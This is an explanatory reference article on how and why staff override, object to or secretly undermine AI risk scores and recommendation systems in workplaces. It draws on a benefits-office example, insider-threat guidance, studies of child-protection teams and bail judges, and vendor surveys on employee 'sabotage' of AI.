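# When staff override or undermine an organisation's AI: justified objection and sabotage

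## What counts as an override, an objection or sabotage?

Many organisations use software to assess people, claims, patients or risks, and leave a member of staff to decide whether to act on the result. A judge may see a risk score before setting bail, and a child-protection worker may see one before opening an investigation. Health insurers and banks sort claims and payments similarly. The result, called an "AI assessment" here, can be a score, a ranking, a flag or a recommendation. Some systems apply a fixed formula, such as a points table written in advance by officials. Others compute a statistical risk score, with weights fitted to past cases. The newest use large AI models that read whole documents and return a written recommendation.

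Some staff openly overrule an AI system's result, some argue against the system as a whole, and some secretly work against it, often in the sincere belief that they are preventing harm. A manager may see a secret act as sabotage when a colleague sees it as a matter of conscience, so the terms need to be defined before anyone's conduct can be judged.

### How a score becomes a decision

In a hypothetical example, a benefits office uses a statistical model to look for fraud. Engineers fitted the model to old claims that investigators had already checked. It uses each claim's declared income, address, bank account, household members and earlier claims to calculate a risk score between 0 and 1. Any claim that scores above a set threshold is flagged as probable fraud. This flag is a recommendation, and the office's rule is to suspend the claim unless a caseworker overrides the flag.

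The office has 200 caseworkers. Each handles 100 flagged claims a month and overrides about 10 of them, so the office has 20,000 flags, about 2,000 overrides and about 18,000 suspensions a month. The override rate, meaning the share of AI assessments that staff override, is about 10 percent. Since suspension is the default, a caseworker who does nothing has in effect accepted the flag, and the log records the same result whether the caseworker considered the claim and agreed or wasn't paying attention. These caseworkers see only flagged claims, so they can override only in favour of payment. In other systems, staff can also override a low score and treat the case as serious.

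The office counts suspending an honest claimant as three times as bad as paying a false claim. If p is the probability that a claim is false, the expected harm is 3 × (1 − p) from suspending it and 1 × p from paying it. These are equal when p is 0.75, so suspension is the less harmful choice only when the probability of fraud is above 75 percent. A caseworker can therefore think a claimant is probably cheating and still have a good reason to pay.

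If the scores were accurate probabilities, the office would set its threshold at 0.75. The office would have to test whether they are accurate. The threshold is a choice somebody made, and a manager who lowers it to 0.6 gets more flags from the same model. Staff can disagree with any part of this system. One caseworker thinks an income figure is out of date. Another thinks the model scores people in shared housing too high, and a third accepts the scores but thinks it wrong to stop anyone's money before a hearing.

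### Who the insiders are

*Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, including contractors and repair people. For a decision system, the relevant group is smaller: the people whose jobs give them access to the system or authority over its results.

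In the benefits office, caseworkers enter many of the facts the score depends on, and they have the power to override it. Supervisors review the caseworkers' work and set their targets. Analysts watch the error figures and adjust the threshold. Engineers, who may work for an outside supplier, choose the training data and maintain the code.

Staff can weaken the system without overriding it. A caseworker who slightly overstates an income, or leaves out a second address, may keep a score below the threshold that triggers a flag. Nobody will count that as an override, because the system recorded no flag. Changing data is also a familiar method in ordinary computer sabotage. The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), from Carnegie Mellon University, lists changes to critical data as the most common sabotage method in its file of insider incidents,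 with 135 cases, against 91 for deleted data and 42 for malicious code. The file contains only publicly disclosed cases in which a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable, so it is a poor guide to how often staff quietly adjust a form.

It also gives a skewed idea of who might do so. CERT's *Overview*, from the Carnegie Mellon programme that keeps the file, describes the typical IT saboteur as a technical user with privileged access, such as a system administrator or a programmer. That profile suits attacks on servers, but when a score depends on facts that staff type in, anyone who enters them can tamper with it.

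### Four questions that people run together

Accounts of staff who defied a system tend to conflate four questions: whether the person was authorised, whether they acted openly, whether they sincerely believed the system was wrong, and whether they were right.

An employee with a valid password to a record may still have no authority to change it. Gardner and colleagues list misuse of authorised access as a separate threat.

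An act is open if the people responsible for the system could learn from the ordinary record that it happened and who did it. If a caseworker's override is logged under her name, it is open even if she keeps her motives to herself. But if she picks a false reason code (the standard category staff must choose to explain an override), the act is partly hidden.

Judging whether an objection is sincere requires knowing what the person objects to. A person may doubt one flag, the model, or the whole policy of suspending people on suspicion, and may sincerely object to one of these while using another as a pretext.

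A caseworker can be right about a claimant but wrong about the model, or the reverse. A fraud flag is mistaken if the claimant was honest. But one honest claimant doesn't show that a fraud score of 0.8 was wrong, because one in five claims with an accurate score of 0.8 will be honest.

The answers vary independently. In the invented cases below, the act stays the same across each row, while the belief behind it and the facts change by column.

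| The act | Sincere, and the system was wrong | Sincere, but the system was right | Not sincere, but the system was wrong | Not sincere, and the system was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised and open: a caseworker overrides a flag under her own name | She trusts a new payslip, and it is genuine | She trusts a new payslip, and it is forged | She wants to avoid the paperwork of a suspension; the claimant happens to be honest | She wants to avoid the paperwork; the claim is false |
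| Authorised but covert: an analyst with power over the threshold raises it and hides the change | He thinks the borderline flags hit honest people, and they do | He thinks so, but most borderline claims are false | He wants fewer complaints to answer; the borderline flags were bad anyway | He wants fewer complaints; the flags were sound |
| Unauthorised but open: a trainee without override rights releases a payment and emails his supervisor | He has spotted a real mix-up of two claimants | He has misread the file | He wants to embarrass the supervisor; the claimant is honest | He wants to embarrass the supervisor; the claim is false |
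| Unauthorised and covert: an engineer secretly removes a data field from the model | She thinks the field singles out honest tenants, and it does | She thinks so, but the field was a fair guide to fraud | She is angry about a lost promotion; the field was faulty | She is angry about a lost promotion; the field was sound |

Every column in a row can have the same computer log entry, in which case any difference between the columns must lie outside that entry.

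The engineer in the first column of the last row sincerely believes the data field is unfair, and she is right. Her act is still sabotage because she acted secretly and had no authority to remove the field. Her defenders will point to the unfair field and her critics to the secrecy, though they may agree on all the facts.

People who object openly can also be acting out of self-interest. Suppose a caseworker who earns overtime from manual checks tells a staff meeting that the score flags too many people in shared housing, and he would say this whatever the figures were. He may still be right, so his motive is no reason to leave the figures unchecked.

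### Override, objection and covert undermining

An override is a decision by an authorised person that departs from the AI's assessment in a particular case. It is corrective if the assessment was mistaken in that case. The trainee in the table did not make an override in this sense, because he was not authorised to make the decision.

An objection is an openly stated disagreement, either with one assessment or with the system as a whole. Objections and overrides often occur separately. A caseworker who thinks well of the score may override a flag because a document arrived after the model had run. Her colleague may think the score is indefensible and write to the head of the office about it, but still accept flags because those are his instructions. Someone who counted only overrides would mistake him for a supporter of the system.

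Covert undermining is hidden action that weakens the system or its influence, whatever the motive. For example, a caseworker might, out of laziness, mark every override "new evidence received" because it is the first item in the menu. She intended no harm, but analysts who study overrides to improve the model will be misled. Sabotage is covert undermining that is meant to make the system or its decisions fail.

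"Fail" has to mean "fail to work as designed". The benefits system fails when its flags no longer follow from the true facts and the chosen threshold, or when staff who are supposed to act on the flags secretly do not. If "fail" meant "produce bad results", nobody could call the engineer a saboteur without first deciding whether the data field was unfair, and so whether the engineer was right.

Sabotage does not require an override. A caseworker who hates the system might accept every flag, including those he knows are wrong, hoping that the resulting complaints will get it shut down. He never overrides the system, and he has the authority to accept each flag. This is still sabotage because he hides what he knows about those claims, honest people lose money as a result, and he wants the system to fail.

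### What others mean by sabotage

Early in the twentieth century, trade unionists used the word "sabotage" for deliberately slow or shoddy work as well as for wrecking machinery. In everyday speech it now mostly means wrecking. In Workforce, a magazine for personnel managers, a consultant from the security firm Pinkerton's says that "overtness" distinguishes sabotage and that it can be violent. The same article separates sabotage of equipment and operations from sabotage of people, meaning political manoeuvres to damage a career or a reputation.

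Labour researchers have focused more on grievance. In *Sabotage In The Workplace*, Ambrose, Seabright and Schminke (2002) found that unfair outcomes, unfair procedures and unfair personal treatment each added to the severity of the sabotage. In a later chapter, *Two Images Of Workplace Sabotage*, Seabright, Ambrose and Schminke (2011) described the saboteur as a mistreated and angry employee who vents that anger or takes revenge in one extreme act. A caseworker who calmly alters a field in a few files each month, out of concern for the claimants, fits that description poorly.

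Security guidance defines sabotage in terms of harm to the organisation. CISA describes it as deliberate action to harm an organisation's physical or virtual infrastructure, with examples ranging from deleting code to ignoring maintenance procedures. CERT's *Insider IT Sabotage* refers to using information technology to "direct specific harm at an organization or an individual", and cites a former system administrator who wiped out 18 months of cancer research. *Insider Threats in Government*, from Indiana's state government, covers disruption of operations as well as damage to equipment. Tampering with a score is closer to disrupting operations, but the disruption must be meant "to cause harm or financial loss".

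Sincere saboteurs are hard to classify as insider threats. CISA divides these threats mainly into unintentional ones, which come from negligence or accident, and intentional ones, which it ties to personal benefit or a personal grievance. The engineer who removes a field to protect honest tenants is not careless, and she is not acting for personal gain or out of a personal grievance. *Malicious Insider Threats*, a research summary, has much the same split between malicious insiders and those who err or neglect their duties. *Seven Science Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* quotes a 2017 scheme from the Institute for Critical Infrastructure Technology that does include people like her. It counts as malicious those who evade security measures to expose wrongdoing out of "a misguided sense of idealism". Putting her in that category means treating her as wrong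 and ill-intentioned before anyone has looked at the data field.

The guidance has other purposes, such as protecting data, buildings and lives, and a security officer dealing with a deleted database has little use for fine distinctions of motive. CISA revised its insider-threat guide in September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material on AI concerns its use to manipulate or deceive. That is a different problem from employees undermining an AI system because they distrust it.

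For that problem, it makes sense to leave motive out of the definition and include secrecy. People can then agree on what the engineer did before they investigate whether she was sincere or right. (Courts have their own tests of intent.) Secrecy matters because everyone else relies on the record. When a caseworker openly refuses to suspend a claim, her supervisor can reverse the decision, agree with it, or report a fault in the model. If she secretly changes the income figure instead, the model returns a low score and the office counts the claim as one that raised no suspicion. If the engineers later train the model on that file, they will train it on a figure she made up. Her colleagues cannot correct her if she was mistaken, and they do not learn that the system has a fault if she was right.

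A drawback of this usage is that an employee who smashes a server in front of the whole office is not a saboteur, though most people would call him one and the Pinkerton's consultant would think him a textbook case. His act can be called "open destruction", which is easy to notice. A caseworker who secretly changes one date to spare one family a suspension does commit sabotage in this sense, as did the administrator who erased the cancer research. How serious each act was, and whether it could be excused, depends on what the person knew, what else they could have done and who bore the damage.

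## Why do staff distrust AI assessments, and what do they do about it?

Staff may distrust an AI assessment for several reasons, any of which can lead to the same override. A caseworker in the benefits office may have seen the fraud model flag an obviously honest claimant last week. She may know something about today's claimant that nobody entered in the database, or she may think the office shouldn't suspend anyone's payments on suspicion. She may not understand how the model reaches its scores, or she may worry that it will take her job. Psychologists have run controlled experiments on how seeing a model make mistakes affects people's trust in it. The evidence on fear of job loss is much weaker, and most of it comes from surveys by companies that sell software.

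Staff usually act on their distrust in undramatic ways. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of child-protection teams in Colorado discussing real cases. The teams looked at the score, found reasons to discount it when they disagreed with it, and nearly always kept to their own decision. Researchers doing fieldwork elsewhere have met staff who stall, adjust what goes into a system or pretend to use it. The much-quoted figure that 29 percent of employees admit to sabotaging their company's AI strategy comes from a software vendor and includes a good deal of behaviour that is not sabotage.

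### Seeing the system make a mistake

In the experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people chose whether their bonus would depend on forecasts by a statistical model or by a person. In several experiments, the task was to use business students' applications to predict how well they would do. Before choosing, some participants watched the model make forecasts, some saw human forecasts, some saw both and some saw neither. Those who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it, even though it was more accurate than the humans, and even when they had just seen it do better. Participants forgave a person more readily than a model for the same mistake.

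Reluctance to use a model after seeing it make mistakes is called "algorithm aversion". It leads to more mistakes when staff judge less accurately than the model does. Suppose a fraud model is wrong on 20 of every 100 claims it flags, and caseworkers judging the same claims without it would be wrong on 30. A caseworker who ignores the model because she has seen some of its mistakes will make ten more mistakes per 100 claims than the model would have.

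*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) found that participants chose to use a model's forecasts far more often when they could adjust them than when they had to accept them unchanged. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, even when it was only a few points. An organisation that gives staff a right to override its system may therefore get more use out of it. The finding also suggests that some adjustments reflect a wish to have a say, and an analyst can learn little from these about where the model is wrong.

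Later work has limited the original claim. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The preference weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and experienced professionals relied on the algorithm less than lay people did. These participants had not first seen the algorithm fail. The two sets of results are consistent if people start out fairly willing to trust an algorithm but lose that trust when they see it err, especially if they consider themselves experts.

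Caseworkers, judges and nurses think of themselves as experts and see errors every week, so aversion may play a part in how they respond. But participants in the forecasting experiments had little information beyond what the model already used. A caseworker with a new payslip has information the model lacks, and the laboratory results with students are not enough reason to call her biased.

### Private information and different goals

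Private information means relevant facts that a member of staff has and the system does not. Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025), in *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, looked for it in a Central European bakery chain where bakers can overrule an AI system's forecasts. The researchers analysed almost a million forecasting decisions and interviewed staff. They concluded that the bakers overruled the forecasts deliberately, drawing on what they could see and sense on the spot and on aims that had little to do with economic efficiency.

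These two reasons need different responses. Suppose a baker overrules a sales forecast because she has heard that the road outside will be closed tomorrow. Better data would settle that disagreement. But if she overrules it because she thinks a decent bakery should have full shelves at closing time, even a perfect forecast wouldn't change her mind. Interviews are a good way to learn about such aims, though people may describe a hunch as craft knowledge when asked why they overruled a machine. Whether the bread sold better as a result is a separate question, and the next section considers it for other workplaces.

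A difference in goals can look like distrust of the model. A caseworker in the benefits office might accept every score as accurate but think a wrongful suspension is nine times as bad as a wrongful payment, while the office treats it as three times as bad. By the office's own formula, her threshold for suspending a claim would be 0.9 instead of 0.75, so she would override every flag between the two. An analyst who later checked those claims would find that at least three-quarters of them were false, and might conclude that she is bad at spotting fraud. But she expected that result and accepts it to avoid more wrongful suspensions. Retraining her on how the model works would not change her decisions, because she disagrees with the office's weighting.

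### Not seeing how the system works

Staff at the fashion company Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, accepted recommendations more often from an algorithm that was hard to follow than from a simple one. Many designers have assumed the opposite, that staff trust a system more when they can follow its reasoning. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* describes the study, in which Kellogg, DeStefano, Menietti and Vendraminelli gave recommendations to employees who decide how many of each product to send to each shop. For half of the decisions, the recommendation was a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, it came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays.

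Interviews suggested that employees overruled the simple formula because they could follow its logic. When it gave a surprising number, they went back over that logic and made up a story about where it had gone wrong, which the researchers called "overconfident troubleshooting". They couldn't do this with the machine-learning model, and knowing that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it reassured them.

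The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of opacity, because the two models also used different data and colleagues' involvement counted in favour of the opaque one. The researchers attribute the result to the combination of peer involvement and the inability to question the model. A company that hid its formulas without involving staff could not count on the same result.

This also doesn't show that opacity improves decisions. Staff who accept a recommendation because they have no way to argue with it will accept its errors too. And the child-protection teams in Colorado had no trouble finding fault with their model, even though they understood little about it.

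### Fear for one's job

Executives trust AI more than workers do. Fortune (2026) reported in April that 61 percent of executives trusted AI for complex, business-critical decisions, compared with 9 percent of workers. This may be partly because workers know more about how the tools perform, or because they have more to lose from them.

The most quoted figures on workers' motives come from surveys by Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence. *Generative AI adoption in the enterprise* (Writer, 2025) reports the main reasons given by employees who said they were working against their company's AI strategy. The most common, at 33 percent, was that AI diminished their value or creativity, while 28 percent each cited not wanting AI to take over their job, security problems and low-quality tools. In the 2026 survey, according to *Gen Z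 workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026), 30 percent cited fear of losing their job, 28 percent cited security risks, and 26 percent each cited lost value or creativity and a badly executed strategy.

Angelo's headline puts job fear first, but security was only two points behind. Respondents could evidently give several reasons, which mix self-interest with complaints a conscientious employee might make, and one person can hold both. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a higher figure for job fear from a different survey, by Software Finder, in which 45 percent said they held back because they feared becoming replaceable.

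Dean Furman, who trains South African companies in the use of AI, told TechCentral how the fear can affect what staff do. An employee who discovers that a two-day task now takes 20 minutes may prefer not to tell her managers, because they would be delighted. Furman said this happens more where staff regard their leaders as ruthless. This is one consultant's judgement, but the motive he describes has nothing to do with the tool making mistakes.

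### What Colorado child-protection teams did with a risk score

Eiermann and colleagues studied recordings of what staff said to one another while deciding, whereas most studies of distrust ask people about it afterwards or infer it from their decisions. The human services department of Douglas County, Colorado, receives reports of suspected abuse or neglect from teachers, nurses, police officers and relatives. Teams of caseworkers read each report and either assign it for investigation or "screen it out", which means the county takes no further action. In a randomised trial, the county showed a statistical risk score to some teams but not others. It videotaped 52 meetings, which yielded 41 usable recordings covering 207 reports.

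The score runs from 1 to 20 and estimates the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of removal, while those with a score of 20 had a 35 percent chance. The model draws on 460 items from past child-welfare and public-benefits records but uses nothing from the new report. Caseworkers learned this in a three-hour training session, where they also learned that the score did not oblige them to do anything.

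Teams read the family's history and then the new report, and discussed the case until they reached a view, which took about ten minutes on average. They then opened the score, with instructions to take it into account in the final decision. This order protects the caseworkers' independent judgement, but it also means they see the score after committing themselves in front of their colleagues.

When the score agreed with the team's view, staff were pleased and moved on. One caseworker said that when the score supports your decision, "you're good". Eiermann and colleagues saw staff question only scores that disagreed with the team, so an error that happened to match the team's view would have gone unnoticed.

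Caseworkers had little use for scores in the middle of the range. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another dismissed such scores as useless. A team that was unsure about a complicated report opened the score, found an 8 and felt that it didn't help. An 8 meant that the chance of removal was under 5 percent, less than a seventh of the chance at the top of the scale. The screen showed these percentages next to the score, and the teams could have agreed on a level of risk that called for an investigation, but nobody mentioned the percentages in any of the discussions. Caseworkers read the score as a mark out of 20, so an 8 looked middling to them.

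Very high and very low scores got more attention. When such a score contradicted the team's view, the caseworkers usually explained it away by saying that the model relied too much on the past, gave too much weight to particular risk factors such as alcohol, or lacked the context.

The explanations varied in quality, but the complaint about context was often sound. Five cases are good examples of private information. In four, the caseworkers screened out a report because the family already had a social worker or a parent had already gone to a substance-abuse counsellor. In the fifth, they noted that the past allegations concerned a parent the child no longer stayed with overnight, while the new concern was about a step-parent.

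Other explanations rested on a misunderstanding. Caseworkers could see parents' criminal records and often assumed that these raised the score, but the developers had left them out of the model. One caseworker explained a low score by saying that the only history was a drink-driving charge, which the model could not have used. But she was right about her larger point, that the score took no account of the family's recent crisis.

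Sometimes the team was assessing something different from what the model predicted. A suspected neglect case had a score of 19, and a caseworker argued that this was too high because the child wasn't malnourished, had soap to wash with and had got home from school that day. Those facts help show whether the new report described neglect, but they are much weaker evidence about the chance that the authorities would remove the child within the next two years, which is what the score measured. The team could have been right to screen out the report even if the score was accurate.

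A high score changed the decision in only two cases. In the first, the team had planned to screen out an allegation of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, it reconsidered some cuts that might have come from scratching. The second case was an allegation of sexual abuse. The team had planned no new investigation because the child already had an open case, but a caseworker saw a score of 20, said she was not comfortable, and alerted the colleagues handling that case. Both changes increased intervention, which suggests that caseworkers are more afraid of missing a child in danger than of troubling a family unnecessarily.

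Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether higher scores went with more investigations and found no association (regression coefficient −0.02 per point, standard error 0.04). But the sample is too small to rule one out. Within the 95 percent confidence interval, the odds of investigation could be about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. A true link close to zero would be a little surprising, because the caseworkers' decisions and the model's scores were both assessments of danger to the same children. They should agree fairly often even if no caseworker ever looked at the score.

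The caseworkers did not resist the tool openly or treat it as a threat to their authority. Eiermann and colleagues point out that the score was new at the time and that child-welfare staff have shorter careers and weaker positions than, say, judges. The caseworkers also knew they were on camera, which would discourage anyone from showing contempt for an official procedure. The study covers one county, which has since changed both the model and the meetings.

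Hardly any of this would appear in an override rate. The Douglas County score came without a recommendation, so a team that screened out a child with a score of 19 did not override anything. In the benefits office, where suspension is the default, the same scepticism would produce many overrides.

### Foot-dragging, adjusted inputs and pretended use

Staff in other workplaces have put up more determined resistance. Christin (2017), in *Algorithms in Practice*, compared web newsrooms, where software tracks the popularity of articles, with criminal courts that use risk scores. She found that journalists and legal professionals limited the influence of these tools in similar ways. Some criticised the tools openly. Some used them late, little or not at all. Others gamed them by adjusting the inputs, or how they were counted, to get the result they wanted.

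Open criticism counts as objection here. Foot-dragging is harder to classify, since a judge who never opens the page with the risk score may be protesting or just busy. If she is free to ignore the score and does so openly, she isn't undermining the system. Adjusting the inputs is covert undermining. A probation officer who does it may sincerely believe he is correcting the score, but the judge who relies on it doesn't know that it partly reflects his opinion.

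Brayne and Christin (2021), in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, compared a police department with criminal courts and traced much of the resistance to threats to professional standing. Police officers and legal professionals feared that the tools would devalue their skills and let managers watch them more closely. They responded by dragging their feet and obscuring the data the systems collected. The tools were meant to limit discretion, but Brayne and Christin argue that they moved it to less visible places. This helps explain the calm in Douglas County, where the score was used to monitor families, not to rate caseworkers, and the team kept the final decision.

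In *Make Way for the Algorithms*, Pachidi, Berends, Faraj and Huysman (2021) followed a telecommunications company's sales department as data specialists introduced a model to predict what customers would buy. The account managers relied on personal contact with their customers and did not believe in the model, but they pretended to go along with it and carried on as before. The specialists presented the model in the best possible light, and the account managers' apparent cooperation supported the specialists' case. The company then reorganised its sales work around the model's predictions.

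If the account managers had objected openly, the company would at least have had to hear their reasons, though it might still have overruled them, perhaps rightly. Because they pretended to accept the tool, their managers had a record of staff accepting it, and the account managers lost the way of working they were trying to protect.

Eiermann and colleagues note that officials who must consult a score they think useless may do so only as a formality, which is a milder form of pretence. The caseworker opens the page and the software records a visit, but the score doesn't change the decision. An organisation that measures a system's success by how often staff open it will count these visits as adoption.

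### How many employees commit sabotage?

None of these studies was designed to count how many employees do this. Writer (2026) reported in April that 29 percent of employees, and 44 percent of those in Generation Z, "admit to sabotaging" their company's AI strategy. Writer and Workplace Intelligence had surveyed 1,200 employees and 1,200 senior executives between December 2025 and January 2026. Many news outlets repeated the claim.

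The examples Writer gives of this sabotage are entering company information into public tools, using unapproved tools and refusing to use AI. ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* adds opting out of AI training and ignoring company guidelines. Someone who pastes a contract into an unapproved chatbot may be careless with confidential data, but she is not resisting AI and may favour it more than her employer does. An employee who openly declines a training course is objecting. Only two of the acts in the surveys clearly resemble sabotage as defined in this reference: tampering with performance metrics to make AI look bad, and deliberately producing poor work with it.

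Neither Writer's announcement nor its blog post on the 2026 survey gives a separate share for those two acts. The 2025 report, based on 800 American employees, put the total at 31 percent and broke it down as follows.

| Conduct | Share of employees, 2025 | How it would count here |
|---|---|---|
| Entering company information into an unapproved AI tool | 27% | Breach of data rules; no sign of a wish to see the system fail |
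| Using AI tools the employer does not permit | 20% | Breach of rules, possibly by a keen user |
| Knowing of an AI security leak and not reporting it | 16% | Concealment; sabotage only if the employee wants the harm |
| Refusing to use AI tools or outputs | Included in "1 out of 10" | Objection, if open |
| Refusing AI training | Included in "1 out of 10" | Objection, if open |
| Tampering with metrics so that AI seems to underperform | Included in "1 out of 10" | Sabotage, if hidden |
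| Deliberately producing low-quality output | Included in "1 out of 10" | Sabotage, if hidden and meant to make the tool fail |

Writer reports the last four acts together, as things that "1 out of 10 workers" do. That could mean about 10 percent for each act or 10 percent for all four combined. Either way, no more than about one employee in ten admitted to tampering with metrics, and the share could be well below that if the figure covers all four acts.

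The 31 percent total depends heavily on the first row, the 27 percent who put company information into an unapproved tool. The Star's *Survey* treats that 27 percent as a share of all the employees questioned, which is the natural reading. If all of those people count towards the total, only about 4 percent of employees were counted solely for other behaviour, and the total would have barely changed even if nobody had tampered with metrics.

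The 2026 figures also appear inconsistent. According to Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), 35 percent of employees have entered proprietary information into public AI tools. Writer's announcement lists this as an example of sabotage, yet only 29 percent of employees count as saboteurs. Writer must have applied some further test, perhaps of intent, but it doesn't explain it. News accounts also differ about the poor-quality work. Futurism's *Gen Z Sabotaging AI at Work So It Won't Take Their Job* describes it as using bad AI output without fixing it, which could be laziness, while Angelo describes an attempt to make AI look less effective.

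The choice of respondents also affects the total. Writer surveyed only employees who already used generative AI at work, which excluded people who refuse it entirely. According to Writer's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026), respondents came in equal shares from six departments, including marketing, sales and legal. That page lists Australia among the countries surveyed, but the announcement omits it and lists Ireland and the Benelux countries instead. The 2025 report attributes a figure of 41 percent to Millennials and Generation Z together in one place and to Generation Z alone in another. Given the differences in the samples, the change from 31 percent to 29 percent may not mean much, but it doesn't support the idea that sabotage is growing.

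Writer has an obvious interest in the result. It sells enterprise AI platforms, and in its announcement the company's chief customer officer says that firms "need enterprise AI platforms". For a vendor, an employee's use of an unapproved chatbot is a reason for the employer to buy an approved one. Writer calls Workplace Intelligence an independent research firm, but Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study* presents the survey as work for a client, beside a testimonial that praises the "campaigns" the two have run together. This helps explain why so many kinds of conduct ended up under such an alarming word, though it doesn't make the answers false.

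Other surveys don't use the word but have their own limits. Software Finder questioned 1,005 American workers in June 2026. Lichtenberg reports that half described themselves as actively resisting new AI tools, and 13 percent admitted to faking AI use by appearing to work with a tool while doing the task by hand. Only 6 percent thought their managers had an accurate idea of how often staff used the tools. The 13 percent who fake it are doing what the account managers at the telecommunications company did, and the figure is probably the best available guess at how common this is in American offices, although it relies on people admitting that they pretend.

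Employees also hide their use of AI, and more do this than claim to have used AI when they did the work themselves. WalkMe, another software company, commissioned a survey of 2,037 working Americans, which Fortune (2026) reported in August. In it, 32.5 percent admitted to passing off AI-generated work as their own, and 28.3 percent admitted to pretending to know about AI in a meeting, down from 45.2 percent a year earlier.

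All these surveys concern AI tools for general office work. None of them covered whether caseworkers, judges or nurses had altered a risk score, and evidence that office workers paste contracts into a chatbot doesn't show whether these professionals alter scores.

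## When staff override, are they usually right?

Most field studies that compare overrides with the assessments they replaced have found that staff did worse than the system. In one American city, nine in ten bail judges did worse than a risk score when they overrode it. When probation officers changed people's risk levels, the levels predicted rearrest less accurately. But one judge in ten did better than the score, and child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught many scores that a software fault had distorted. The Allegheny workers had the caller's story and the family's records, whereas the judges usually decided from a single report before the hearing began.

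### Missing outcomes

Judging an override means comparing what happened with what would have happened if the staff member had followed the system, but the decision often makes that comparison impossible. For example, a court can see whether a defendant released before trial comes back and whether the police arrest him again, but it can't learn whether he would have offended if the judge detains him. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

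Some mistaken overrides are easier to discover than others. A judge who releases a man against the recommendation may read about his next crime in the newspaper. If she detains a harmless man against the recommendation, nothing will show her the mistake, and after a hundred such cases she may believe she has prevented a hundred crimes. In the benefits office, lenient mistakes are harder to discover. People whose payments the office has wrongly suspended will complain and bring in their payslips, but a false claim that a caseworker has paid may never come to light.

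Suppose that 100 defendants have the same risk score and a judge releases 80 of them. Twelve of the 80 miss a court date or commit a new offence, a misconduct rate of 15 percent. The rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 12 percent, if none of the 20 detained defendants would have done so, to 32 percent, if all of them would have. An analyst can't simply assume that the 20 would have behaved like the 80, because that presumes the judge had no good reason for detaining those 20, and whether she had one is what the analyst is trying to find out.

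### Comparing judges with a bail algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) avoided the problem for bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The detailed figures below come from their working paper. The abstract of the article published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 gives the same main result.

The data cover 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool is a simple statistical risk score. It adds up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions, and converts them into one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone with a 6 for new arrests, about 16 percent of cases, and some form of release for everyone else. Judges may override it for any reason. They released 54 percent of the people it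 recommended detaining and detained 12 percent of those it recommended releasing, an overall override rate of 18 percent. (A defendant who could not pay the bail a judge set counts as detained.)

The court sat day and night with judges on rotating shifts, so among defendants whose cases came up in similar shifts, chance largely decided who got which judge. The judges therefore had similar defendants on average. If two judges released the same share of defendants, but the people one judge released got into more trouble, the difference came from whom each chose to release.

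Lenient judges help fill in the missing outcomes. If a judge released everyone, no outcomes would be missing, and the misconduct rate among the people she released would be the true rate for all defendants. Some judges came close, with release rates above 95 percent, while the strictest released just over 70 percent. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, fitted a straight line and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. If the misconduct rate were 15.7 percent for judges who release 80 percent of defendants and 15.2 percent for those who release 90 percent, the line would reach 14.7 percent at full release. The study's actual estimate for all defendants was also 14.7 percent.

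The same procedure works for any group below a given risk score. The algorithm recommended releasing just over four-fifths of defendants, and the estimate for them was 13.8 percent. If the city had always followed the algorithm, that would have been its misconduct rate. Angelova and colleagues repeated the procedure at other cutoffs to estimate how the algorithm would have done at each judge's own release rate.

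Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate separates skill from leniency. A judge who follows the algorithm's ranking of defendants but wants to release more of them will override many recommendations to detain. The defendants she releases will still have the same misconduct rate as those the algorithm would release at that release rate, because they are the same people. If a judge's released defendants have a higher misconduct rate, she ranked defendants less accurately than the algorithm did.

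By this measure, an estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent did no better than chance. Drawing lots to decide whom to release would have produced a misconduct rate of 14.7 percent, the rate for defendants as a whole, and most judges had a higher rate. The 70 percent estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the true share could be under half or nearly all.

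The judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those released committed misconduct. Since the rate for all defendants was 14.7 percent, the people the judges detained were on average less risky than the people they released. Releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct in total, because more people would have been free to commit it.

About seven in ten lenient overrides, in which a judge released a defendant against a recommendation to detain, ended without any trouble, so these findings don't mean that nine in ten overrides went wrong. The misconduct rate for these defendants works out at about 29 percent, which is 14.8 percentage points higher than for defendants released in line with a recommendation. A judge could honestly say that her lenient overrides were usually right, but that would be the wrong comparison, because the algorithm would have released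 the same number of people and chosen them better.

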